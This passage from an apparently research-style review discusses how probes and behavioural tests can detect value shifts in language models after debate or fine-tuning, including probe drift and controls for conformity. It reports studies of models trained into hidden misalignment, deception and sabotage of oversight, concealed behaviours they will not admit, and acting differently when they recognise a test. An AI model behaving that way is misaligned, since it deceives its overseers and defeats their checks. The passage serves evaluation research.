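| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In the Qwen and Gemma models, agents that said "Rome" often still represented "Spain". The logit lens gave readings of at most 0.06 on the same activations. Hiding the agent's first answer tested whether the agent was merely copying the bridge from the reasoning behind that answer. The bridge remained detectable in all four models, so the models could recompute it from the question while stating the majority's answer.

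Hiding the answer also raised the share of questions on which Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8% to 89%, but made Llama give in less often. If A's early statements in favour of autonomy stay in the transcript, they could similarly make A more consistent and affect its activations, which would make B's influence harder to isolate.

### What a low reading means

A near-zero reading can't establish that a model has abandoned a premise, as the Llama result shows. Llama's reading was 0.03 when its first answer was visible and 0.25 when that answer was hidden. In a free debate between copies of Llama, the reading was 0.20 even with the answer visible.

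In another control, a coordinator told agents to state a particular answer whatever they believed. The instruction gave them no reason to change their beliefs, but their bridge readings were 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other models. An agent told what to say doesn't need to work out its own answer, so Ni and Zou treat a positive reading as informative and a near-zero one as inconclusive. Similarly, a low autonomy reading when A repeats B's conclusion might mean only that A is not weighing autonomy at that moment.

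Positive readings also depend on the threshold and the model. The reading falls to 0.12 in Qwen3.5-4B and to zero in the other models when the threshold is the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100. Without any threshold, the Jacobian lens still ranks the bridge above the control entity in all four models, but its advantage over the logit lens disappears in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly reverses in Gemma. *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the Jacobian lens is informative mainly in intermediate layers and works mostly with single tokens. A priority such as "individual autonomy over conformity" doesn't correspond to one token, so a value probe may suit it better.

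A lens reading also does not show that the model uses the information, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) states the same limit for its own use of the lens. Ni and Zou therefore took agents that had given in and steered them by adding the lens direction for the original bridge. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases, against 8% for a control bridge. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%. Adding the bridge direction had no effect in Gemma or Llama, although adding the direction for the answer itself worked in all four models.

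These steering results are exploratory, because the researchers chose the best steering strength afterwards, and in Qwen3.6-27B the confidence intervals for the two bridges meet. In the Qwen models, the retained premise was probably still usable. Gemma's bridge was about as easy to read as Qwen3.6-27B's, but steering with it changed nothing, so how easily a bridge can be read is a poor guide to whether it influences the answer.

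The bridge is also much simpler than a value. Representing "Spain" while saying "Rome" suggests that an agent complied without changing its view of the facts. But a value shift would change how much weight A gives to autonomy and conformity, and detecting both would not show which one A prioritises.

### Whether a hidden trace affects later behaviour

A trace matters if it changes what a model does outside the test. Wang and colleagues found such a case in a model they had trained to cheat on programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before this training, and other tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight. In their other experiments, misalignment became visible once the share of bad training examples was high enough. This is weaker evidence because the models trained on higher shares were different models,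 so their behaviour doesn't show what the model with 5% bad examples would have done.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a similar mixture, combining insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate rose to 22.3% with only 20% insecure code, and some misalignment appeared even with 5%.

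The trigger can also be a topic. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Fine-tuning A on B's essays about road safety could similarly make A favour rules only when a prompt resembles those essays, in which case an average over general questions would miss the change.

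The two studies complement each other well, but the argument for probes is still incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues did not measure the toxic persona feature, and they mixed in conversations, whereas Wang and colleagues mixed in secure code. Nobody has shown that the feature's activity in a particular model predicts which prompts will bring out that model's bad behaviour.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides more direct evidence from an intervention. In some safety evaluations, the Jacobian lens detected words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the situation as a test. Removing these representations sometimes caused malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown, so the internal measure had identified something that affected the behavioural result. Such a measure would be useful if A acted differently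 during value tests, though a change in how A recognises tests would not be a change in its values.

### Whether better behavioural tests would be enough

The premise with the weakest support is that behavioural tests could not find the same change with as little effort. Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment by changing the prompt, without access to the model's activations. They knew what the training data looked like, so they knew which prompts to try. A researcher who has B's essays or the debate transcript would have the same advantage when testing A.

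Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared internal and behavioural measures in *AuditBench*, where the investigator doesn't know what to look for. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised that rate to 58.0%.

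Tools that used activations did worse than the best tools that didn't. Averaged over five such tools, success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing. Success changed little on models that had learned it from example conversations. One tool, which steered the model towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. The investigator was part of the problem, because it sometimes failed to use a tool or to separate useful results from noise.

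This result is less favourable to internal evidence than the one in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. A likely reason is that the investigator in that study saw the difference between a model and its original version, which none of the five tools in AuditBench showed. A researcher tracking A would normally have its earlier version and a particular value in mind, so the task is easier than an open-ended search. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results from deliberately implanted behaviours may not carry over to those that arise naturally. A diffuse shift after contact with B could be harder to find by either method.

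*Pando* (2026) compared internal methods with prompting on models that explained their own behaviour faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. Prompting did at least as well as every internal method when the explanations were faithful. When they were misleading or absent, gradient-based attribution methods, which measure how strongly changes in the input affect the output, had an advantage. Probes are therefore more likely to be worth using if A can't describe its priorities accurately or has learned to conceal them.

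Internal readings may not improve a decision even when they contain extra information. Ni and Zou let copies of each model debate freely and compared the most common stated answer with the most common answer read from the lens. After one round, the stated answer was at least as accurate in all four models. In Qwen3.5-4B, for example, it was right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for the lens answer.

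### Measures between speech and activations

A model's stated answer omits much of the information in its output probabilities. A model that gives "agree" a probability of 95% and one that gives it 55% will usually give the same answer. If the model's operator makes these probabilities available, they can reveal a weakening preference without any probe.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) comes closer to studying values than the experiments on facts do. Groups of two or three models debated 50 survey questions on political and social issues. One set of groups combined GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, which come from different developers. The models received friendly, neutral or hostile instructions at different turns. After each reply, they reported how much they agreed with the other model's argument and gave their own answer to the survey question.

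The instructions had a large effect on reported agreement. Across groups, models strongly agreed in 70.7–96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5–19.3% of hostile ones. But in two-model debates they changed their answers in only about 5% of turns, and in every setting more than 92% of final answers matched the initial ones. A researcher who tracked A's tone would therefore greatly overestimate how far its position had moved. These rates of change are far below those Geng and colleagues found, probably in part because the debates in Geng and colleagues' study were longer and more competitive.

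Qian measured the probability that Qwen and Inkling each gave to the answer they already held. After a peer disagreed, this rose by 3.0 percentage points for Qwen and fell by 1.3 points for Inkling. Stating an answer for the first time raised Qwen's probability for its chosen answer from 45.9% to 93.0%, a much larger effect than any argument had. This fits the Qwen results in *Silent Dissent*, where an agent's visible earlier answer made it less likely to yield.

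The second measure was how strongly a model endorsed its earlier written position, on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Qian calculated the expected rating from the probability *p*(*k*) of each rating *k*:

*μ* = Σ *k* *p*(*k*)

If a model gives 6 a probability of 80% and 7 a probability of 20%, the expected rating is 6.2. Qian compared this rating after the peer's real argument with the rating after neutral filler of about the same length:

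effect of the argument = *μ*(argument) − *μ*(filler)

When both models were leaning towards disagreement, Qwen's rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the argument. Inkling's rating barely moved, from 6.97 to 6.84. Qwen usually kept its answer but no longer fully endorsed the reasons it had given, so looking only at its answer would have missed the change.

The pattern was the same under stronger opposition, when Qian instructed one model to argue against the other's position regardless of its own view. The recipients changed their answers in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the natural debates. Qwen's endorsement of its earlier position fell by 1.23 points, more than twice as much as in the natural debates, while Inkling's fell by 0.20.

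Lower endorsement may mean that a model has accepted a correction to one of its reasons without changing its priorities. In one debate, Inkling conceded that a university education is not a fundamental right but still rejected the claim that it matters more for boys than for girls. Qian describes the ratings as responses to a particular context, not as lasting beliefs. The models also gave these ratings with reasoning switched off, but debated with it on.

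Even so, these ratings don't require labelled training texts, a choice of layer or the assumption that autonomy corresponds to a direction. A study of A could collect them for the same pairs of answers that a probe would score. An autonomy probe would justify the extra work only if it detected changes that the ratings miss or predicted later choices better.

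## How a drifting or unstable probe can fake a shift

A probe's reading can change while the value it is supposed to measure stays the same. Fine-tuning can move a model's representations relative to a fixed probe (probe drift). A conversation can change what a direction represents even though the weights stay fixed. A direction can also be partly noise if researchers estimated it from too few texts or only one kind of text. Any of these problems could make model A appear to have moved towards model B's values when it hasn't, or hide a real move.

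### Rotation and translation

Suppose again that activations have only two components. In A, texts that endorse autonomy produce the activation (1, 0) and texts that reject it produce (−1, 0). A probe fitted to these texts uses the first component as its score. The activations for A's own answers to some test questions average (0.2, 0), so their average score is 0.2.

Fine-tuning might rotate all the activations by 30 degrees anticlockwise without changing what A favours. The endorsing texts then produce (0.87, 0.5) and the rejecting texts (−0.87, −0.5). A frozen probe, which researchers fit before the change and apply unchanged afterwards, gives the endorsing texts 0.87 and A's answers 0.17 instead of 0.2, so A's preference for autonomy seems to have weakened slightly. A refitted probe, trained again on the changed model's activations for the same texts, uses the new direction (0.87, 0.5)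 and returns the original scores of 1, −1 and 0.2.

Fine-tuning might instead add (0.5, 0) to every activation. The frozen probe's scores then all rise by 0.5, to 1.5 for endorsing texts, −0.5 for rejecting texts and 0.7 for A's answers. A's answers are still as far from each group of texts as before, but their higher score looks like a large move towards autonomy. Refitting the probe keeps its direction and moves its zero point to the new midpoint between the groups, which restores the original scores.

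The frozen probe's AUC stays at 1 in both cases, because every endorsing text still scores above every rejecting one. AUC compares scores within one model, so it can't detect a change that moves every score by the same amount. Studies of whether probes still work after fine-tuning mostly report AUC, but tracking a value shift depends on the level of the scores.

On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos found that probes for unsafe requests scored 29–42% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests above their default threshold in the base models, and 38–68% in the distilled ones. Yet the AUC for separating these requests from toxic ones changed by at most 0.042. Someone who looked only at the scores might conclude that distillation had made the models represent more requests as unsafe.

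A rotation distorts scores more when activations lie far from zero. If a large component shared by all texts puts the two groups at (1, 10) and (−1, 10), the same 30-degree rotation gives frozen scores of −4.13 and −5.87, so both groups would seem to reject autonomy strongly. Real activations contain a few very large components. Tsatsos found that these dominated cosines computed from unscaled activations, and that the cosines ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across subsets of the data in a single model.

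Besides the rotations that Elhage and colleagues describe, other transformations of the residual stream can leave a model's behaviour unchanged. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that one can multiply the activations at one layer by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect by multiplying the next layer's weights by the matrix's inverse. If the matrix doubles the component that a frozen probe reads, the probe's scores double but the model's answers stay the same. Ordinary training is unlikely to do exactly this, but the example shows that a change in a frozen probe's scores can't establish a value shift by itself.

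### How often frozen probes go stale

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that how often a frozen probe stops working depends mainly on what developers do to the model. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Each probe used the activation at the prompt's last token in one of six layers, and Duan fitted five versions of each on different subsets of the training texts.

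The models then went through up to 12 kinds of update, which were either quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, or fine-tuning with LoRA. The matrices that LoRA adds were kept separate, merged into the weights, or trained on top of a quantised model (QLoRA). This gave 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training subset. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and an AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

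| Update | Combinations | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three families) | 840 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The combinations are not independent tests, because the merged models used the same LoRA matrices as the unmerged ones and almost exactly the same probes failed in both. The percentages therefore come from only a few fine-tuned models and could change considerably with other training data. The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning is better supported, since it appeared in both models and with every threshold Duan tried for defining a large drop.

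Some probes were also much more fragile than others. Large drops occurred in 57.1% of cases for the personal information probe, 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for requests to refuse. This may be partly because two of the seven fine-tuning conditions taught models to remove personal information from text, and so retrained what the personal information probe was reading. Fine-tuning A on B's essays about autonomy could affect an autonomy probe in the same way. But fine-tuning a model to refuse unsafe requests left the refusal probe comparatively stable, so training on a subject doesn't always disrupt the probe for it.

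Duan's and Tsatsos's results agree fairly well on XSTest, the dataset they share, though they seem to conflict overall. Duan's refusal probe used XSTest, and its median change in AUC was only −0.005. Tsatsos, who trained on the same prompts, found almost no loss of AUC after much heavier training. Duan's probe for harmful requests used different prompts and did much worse, so even probes for similar concepts can differ in how well they last. We can't tell from either study how well an autonomy probe would last.

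Tsatsos also tested whether the angle of rotation predicts how much of the separation between the two groups a frozen probe loses. If rotation were the only problem, the probe should keep a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, which was 82–86% for the distilled models. The probes kept 88–98%, probably because part of the rotation was perpendicular to their weights, where it doesn't affect the score.

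Directions unrelated to safety had rotated by similar amounts, including one that separated prompts beginning with "How" from other prompts. A 30-degree rotation in A's autonomy direction would therefore not show that training had affected autonomy in particular.

A's answers are better evidence of what A favours than its processing of a question, so a study of values would ideally probe the response. However, frozen probes may be least reliable there. In a small comparison of 12 cases, Duan found that the probe's AUC fell by 0.082 on the model's response and by 0.030 on the prompt.

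### Repairing a probe without erasing the shift

A probe can go stale while the model still has the information. In 42 cases that Duan examined, training a new probe recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reports a more severe failure in small models still in training. Frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, although the information remained in the activations.

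Realignment makes an old probe usable again by translating the new activations into the old coordinates. Researchers fit a matrix and an offset between the two versions of the model, as they would between two models with different bases, and then apply the old probe to the translated activations. This needs no labels. In Dingeto's experiments, it restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. A map limited to rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance, and recovering the rest required stretching or skewing the activations along roughly 16 to 64 directions.

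Dingeto contrasts this drift with collapse, in which new probes also fail because the information is gone. The collapse was caused by a different training objective, which pulled activations towards a reconstruction of themselves. If a refitted autonomy probe performed poorly on A, that would probably mean A no longer separates the labelled texts linearly at that layer, and the old probe's readings would have no clear meaning.

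Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations. The probe needed no repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. For personal information, AUC returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted to wrongly paired activations made the probes worse, so not just any map would have helped. Recovering half of the lost AUC counted as a repair, which is a lenient criterion, but the recoveries for personal information and harmful requests were nearly complete.

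These repairs can be checked against a fixed standard, because whether a prompt contains a phone number doesn't depend on the model. A value probe has no such standard, because whether A's preferences have changed is what we are trying to find out. A map fitted to turn the new activations into the old ones undoes, as far as it can, everything fine-tuning did, including any change of values. If there are fewer texts than activation components, an unrestricted map can exactly reproduce the old activations for the texts used to fit it. The probe's readings on those texts would then match the old ones even if A's values had reversed.

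Refitting has a similar problem, because it sets the average endorsing text to 1 and the average rejecting text to −1 in the changed model. If fine-tuning has made A represent every statement about rules as more favourable to autonomy, the scale moves too. The calibrated lift in the role-play experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues has the same limit, since it measures movement relative to labelled statements. So a frozen probe may show a false shift, but refitting or realigning it may hide a real one.

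One compromise is to fit the map only on neutral texts, such as recipes and weather reports, and then apply it to the questions about values. The map should remove changes that affect all text and leave those specific to values. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that neutral texts produce (0, 1) and (0, −1), and that the map may only rotate and translate. The table gives the score of A's answers, which was 0.2 before fine-tuning:

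| What fine-tuning moved | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Realigned on neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations, rotated by 30 degrees | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All activations, by (0.5, 0) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Labelled texts and A's answers, by (0.5, 0) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Only A's answers, by (0.5, 0) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Neutral text helps most in the third case, where the refitted probe misses a change that affects everything A processes about autonomy. The fourth case is the easiest to interpret because all three methods detect the change. Even there, the score may have risen because A writes about autonomy in a different style.

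The method works only if the shift doesn't change the model's activations on neutral text, which may not be true. A map fitted on neutral text would remove the traces described in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* along with the drift. This should matter less when the training text is varied.

Neutral texts may also contain too little information about the value direction. In the example they don't vary along the first component at all, so an unrestricted matrix fitted to them could change that component in almost any way. Allowing only rotations and translations solves this in two dimensions, but Dingeto's results suggest that a rotation would leave about half of the real drift in place. However, Duan used one map for all four probes at a given layer, which suggests that a map doesn't have to be fitted separately for each concept.

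### The same problem in questionnaires

Researchers who ask people to rate themselves before and after a treatment face a similar difficulty. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* explains that they generally assume people judge themselves by the same standard both times, and that a difference in scores therefore reflects a true change. When the standard also changes, they call this a response shift.

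Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of response shift, following Sprangers and Schwartz's 1999 definition. According to *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, recalibration is a change in a person's internal standard, reprioritisation is a change in how much each part of a concept matters to them, and reconceptualisation is a change in what they take the concept to mean. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* illustrates recalibration with a patient who rates his pain as 8 out of 10 before radiation therapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he thinks the first rating should have been 6, so by his new standard the pain fell by one point instead of three.

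*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes a programme, studied by Howard and colleagues in 1979, that was meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although they said in interviews that the programme had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected that the programme had changed what participants counted as dogmatic. They proposed a "then-test", in which people rate their earlier selves again after the programme, so that both ratings use the later standard.

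A translation or stretching of A's activations resembles recalibration, and a direction that comes to represent something else resembles reconceptualisation. Reprioritisation makes a quality-of-life score harder to interpret, but a change in the relative importance of autonomy and conformity is what a study of value shift is meant to detect.

Researchers can run something like a then-test on A without relying on memory, because they can keep a copy of the original model. They would apply the refitted probe to both the old and the new activations, then compare the change in score with the change under the frozen probe. After the translation by (0.5, 0), the refitted probe scores A's old answers at −0.3 and its new ones at 0.2, a rise of 0.5, the same as with the frozen probe. After the rotation, the score falls by 0.03 with the frozen probe and rises by 0.03 with the refitted one.

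Opposite signs therefore suggest that the direction has rotated. Matching results make rotation a less likely explanation, but they can't distinguish a new priority from a new tone. The check also requires the two versions of A to share coordinates, which holds only approximately after fine-tuning and may fail after heavy training.

### When the weights stay fixed

A's weights don't change during a conversation, but the same direction may not measure the same thing at the start and the end. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* tested this by re-extracting vectors for traits such as assertiveness while models played different personas. The vectors differed in consistent ways across traits and personas, and these differences corresponded to differences in how well steering and probes worked. A probe fitted on the default assistant may therefore become less accurate as A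 moves away from that persona.

Gilg and colleagues found more overlap between personas. They fitted their probe on the default assistant's choices, so it might have worked on other personas only because those personas had similar preferences. To check, they compared how well the probe and the assistant's own preferences predicted each persona's choices. For the evil persona, the assistant's preferences correlated negatively with its choices (−0.146), while the probe's predictions had a weak positive correlation, so the probe must have picked up something about the persona's own preferences.

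The pattern held for every pair of personas when probes fitted on each of the seven were tested on the other six. But each probe was biased towards the persona it was fitted on. If A adopted a role in a debate, an autonomy probe fitted beforehand might measure a mixture of the role's preferences and the assistant's.

Personas created by fine-tuning can be harder to probe. Probes hardly transferred in either direction between the default Qwen-3.5-122B and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. They did transfer somewhat among fine-tuned characters based on Llama-3.1-8B, so fine-tuning doesn't always make a probe useless. But if a frozen probe's readings have almost no correlation with a changed model's choices, they are weak evidence of what that model prefers, however large the apparent shift.

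The probe may also respond to text in the context that describes a choice A has not made. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) found that probes for secret cooperation between agents mostly detected that an agent had been told to collude, not that it had decided to.

After a debate, A's context contains B's arguments and perhaps an instruction to argue one side. A control without this material can't show whether the probe detects A's decision or the material itself. A closer comparison would use many copies of A that read the same transcript and then make different choices. If the probe gave all of them the same reading, it would be detecting the transcript.

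A classifier that sees only the text is another useful check. The one Gilg and colleagues used did not reverse under the evil persona, but its ratings of true and false statements reversed when the prompt told the model to lie. A reversal can evidently come from the wording of a prompt, so it is better evidence of an internal change if a text classifier doesn't also show it.

Researchers can also run the labelled texts after the transcript to check whether the probe still separates them. In the "opposite day" case, the two groups of answers swapped places on the probe's scale, so an uncorrected reading would have had the wrong sign. But recalibrating in context raises the same dilemma as fine-tuning. If the debate has changed how A represents every statement about rules, the correction removes that change from the reading.

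### Estimating the direction

Even if nothing about A changes, two researchers may obtain different directions for autonomy because they used different example texts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how many texts it takes to get a stable direction. For each of 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants, Braun computed a steering vector from 500 pairs of Llama-2-7B-Chat activations. Braun then drew smaller random samples from those pairs, 25 samples of each size, and compared their vectors with the vector from all 500. For most datasets, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

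A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of 26 degrees, which is well within the range of rotations that Tsatsos found after fine-tuning. If two vectors each had a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction and their errors were independent, the angle between them would be about 36 degrees. Researchers who refit a probe on 100 new pairs could therefore mistake sampling error for drift. Braun's similarities are also somewhat higher than they would be for new texts, because the samples came from the same 500 pairs as the full vector. Using the same texts before and after the interaction should cancel much of the sampling error.

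The mix of texts used to fit a probe can matter more than the number of texts. Gilg and colleagues refitted their probe five times, each time leaving out one of the five sources of tasks. When they left out Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, the estimated preferences for the remaining tasks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.931 with the originals), but the probe's direction had a cosine of only 0.705 with the original one. The direction had turned by about 45 degrees even though the model had not changed. The other four refits had cosines of 0.748 to 0.959.

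Prompt format has an even larger effect. Braun compared seven formats on the same datasets. The formats varied in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer itself. The cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, although the vectors were about equally good at steering on average.

This complicates comparisons between a base model and its chat version. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, for example, replaced the usual system prompts with third-person descriptions of a character called Alex, because base models continue text instead of following instructions. Such a change of format could cause some of the difference between a base model's vector and a chat model's vector.

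A stable vector may still measure the wrong thing. In Braun's experiments, when the prompt included an instruction but no answer, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most datasets. A plausible reason is that every pair contains the same kind of instruction, so its effect dominates the average. Such a vector could mostly detect the instruction.

A better diagnostic is to check whether the differences between the paired activations point in similar directions. Braun found that steering worked more reliably on datasets where they did. Across all datasets, steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the test questions. Where the differences varied in direction, a single direction was probably a poor summary of the behaviour. If the autonomy pairs about helmets and those about vaccination gave very different directions, their average could change because one subject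 had more examples.

The choice of layer adds further uncertainty. When Tsatsos chose the best layer separately for each part of the data, it ranged from 12 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 in Qwen2.5-14B. In Gemma-3-27B, Gilg and colleagues' probe generalised best at layer 32, but steering worked best at layer 23. Researchers who choose a layer after seeing the readings could pick one where A happens to have moved towards B, so they should fix the layer before the interaction or report all the layers they tried.

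### Different vectors with the same effect

Steering is the usual way to check that a direction matters to a model, but it may not identify which direction to measure. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that infinitely many vectors can have the same effect. For a small steering strength *α*, the model's output scores are approximately

*o*(*h* + *αv*) ≈ *o*(*h*) + *αJv*

The matrix *J* describes how a small change in the activation affects each output score. If some other vector *u* has no effect on the output, then *Ju* = 0 and

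*J*(*v* + *u*) = *Jv* + *Ju* = *Jv*

Steering with *v* + *u* therefore gives the same result as steering with *v*, and so does adding any multiple of *u*.

The proof assumes that the model's functions are smooth almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out different levels of the trait, and that steering has some effect. It also relies on the linear approximation, which becomes less accurate as *α* grows. A less secure assumption is that some vector *u* has no effect. Under the strict definition of equivalence, *u* must have no effect for any prompt, even though *J* varies between prompts. A language model has more possible tokens than activation components, so such a vector isn't guaranteed to exist.

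The evidence that some activation directions have no effect on a model's output is indirect. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that activations for 200 prompts varied mainly along 57 to 139 directions, depending on the model and layer. But 200 prompts could not have shown variation along more than 200 directions, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether the remaining directions affect the output.

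Their steering experiments support the weaker claim that many different vectors have similar effects on a trait. They tested five traits, including politeness and agreeableness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. But when the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it moved Qwen's next-token scores 85–105% as far as steering had. The classifiers that rated the traits did not detect most of this change.

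Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared differences of means with the directions along which activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54 but similar effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as strong evidence that very different vectors can be equivalent. It could also mean that neither vector changed the sentiment much, since two weak effects will be similar anyway.

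Even approximate equivalence is a problem for measurement. In the earlier example, A's average activation is (4, 3) after a control text and (4, 6) after the debate. If only the first component affects A's output, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) would steer A equally well, but the dot product with (1, 0) stays at 4 while the dot product with (1, 1) rises from 7 to 10. That increase would look like a large shift even though it has no effect on A's output, and no steering test could have ruled out (1, 1).

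Gilg and colleagues found that several perpendicular probes predicted preferences on similar tasks, so they do not claim to have identified a unique preference direction. Researchers could check whether a shift is specific to one probe by fitting several autonomy probes before the interaction, using different texts, formats and fitting methods. If only one probe's readings shifted when A interacted with B, the most likely explanation would be something peculiar to that probe.

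## A test that ties a measured change to the other model

Suppose a sound probe gives model A a lower autonomy reading after the helmet debate than before it. Model B, the partner trained towards conformity, may have caused the drop, but A has also taken 20 more turns, written a lot of reasoning, processed a long discussion of road safety and perhaps argued an assigned side. Any of these could lower the reading even if B's training had no effect. To attribute the drop to B, a researcher has to compare A with copies of A that went through the same things without B.

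### What changes without a partner

Language models often change their answers when someone merely asks again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured this with five copies of GPT-4o that answered academic multiple-choice questions. The copies disagreed on 1,040 questions, which gave 5,200 pairs of a copy and a question. Each copy then answered again under three separate conditions:

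| Second attempt | Share of answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% |
| After seeing the other copies' answers | 46.9% |
| After seeing their answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

Without the first condition, the other copies would seem to have caused nearly half the answers to change. Subtracting the rate of change in that condition leaves about 10 percentage points. This is a net difference, since the copy changed its answer only after seeing the other answers in 1,094 pairs and only when alone in 581.

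Hao and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition of conformity, in which a copy keeps its answer when alone but adopts another copy's answer after seeing it. Only 39.4% of the changes made after seeing answers meet this definition. Some of those are probably chance, because GPT-4o doesn't always repeat itself. When the researchers sent each request three times on another set of questions, 22.4% of the comparisons between answers showed a difference.

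How often a model changes its answers without peers also depends on the instructions and the model. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. Across models, the rate ranged from 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. A control for A must therefore use A itself, with the same wording as the debate.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying values, since a third of its 2,400 questions concern moral dilemmas, public policy and similar matters. Three copies of a model answer a question, read each other's replies and answer again for three rounds. The matched control, called reflection, uses the same messages and number of rounds but removes the other copies' replies.

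The researchers then took the responses in which a copy changed its answer and made the copy answer before it had written any reasoning. The table shows how often this forced answer was already the new answer that the copy went on to give:

| Model | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

Reading the other replies evidently settles many of the model's answers before it reasons about them. These figures describe when answers change, not how many do. Part of the gap may be because the reflection prompt doesn't point to a particular new answer, so more of the changes under that prompt could come from chance as the model writes.

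In Qwen, neutral filler text before the forced answer left the gap intact, so the number of intervening words doesn't explain it. Reasoning about an unrelated question cut the gap from 43.0 to 4.6 points. Most of that drop came from the reflection figure rising to 48.0%, which is harder to interpret.

The reflection control is especially important for claims about hidden change. On policy questions and moral trade-offs, Qwen's forced answers changed 15 to 20 points more often during debate than its written answers did, but up to 19 points less often than when Qwen reflected without the other copies. A study of latent transfer that lacked this control could have attributed the gap between forced and written answers to hidden persuasion by the other copies.

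Readings from a value probe can drift even without pressure. In *Model vs. User*, the gap between Qwen3-14B's scores for self-direction and security shrank by 0.87 over ten turns in the control, where neither side had instructions to favour a value. It shrank by 1.18 when the simulated user argued for security, so only 0.31 can be attributed to the user's arguments. When the user argued for self-direction, the gap still shrank, by 0.70. Someone comparing only the scores before and after that conversation would have concluded that arguing for self-direction made the model favour it less, although the gap shrank less than in the control. The control also needs to match the conversation's topic, because the conversations that Lu and colleagues studied drifted by different amounts depending on their subject.

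*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) separates several of these causes and tests for change on an unrelated subject. Half of eight copies of a Qwen model received one private briefing and half another. The eight copies then discussed for 30 rounds how to divide a budget. Each copy completed a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after the discussion, and the researchers added up the absolute changes in five traits.

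In the two budget scenarios, this total was 0.92 and 0.91 points higher after discussion than after the briefings alone. But copies that made the same number of model calls without a partner also had totals 0.69 and 0.71 points higher than the briefing-only copies. About three-quarters of the apparent effect of interaction therefore appeared without any interaction. The confidence intervals for the remaining 0.23 and 0.20 points include zero, so the comparison with this control does not establish the title's claim.

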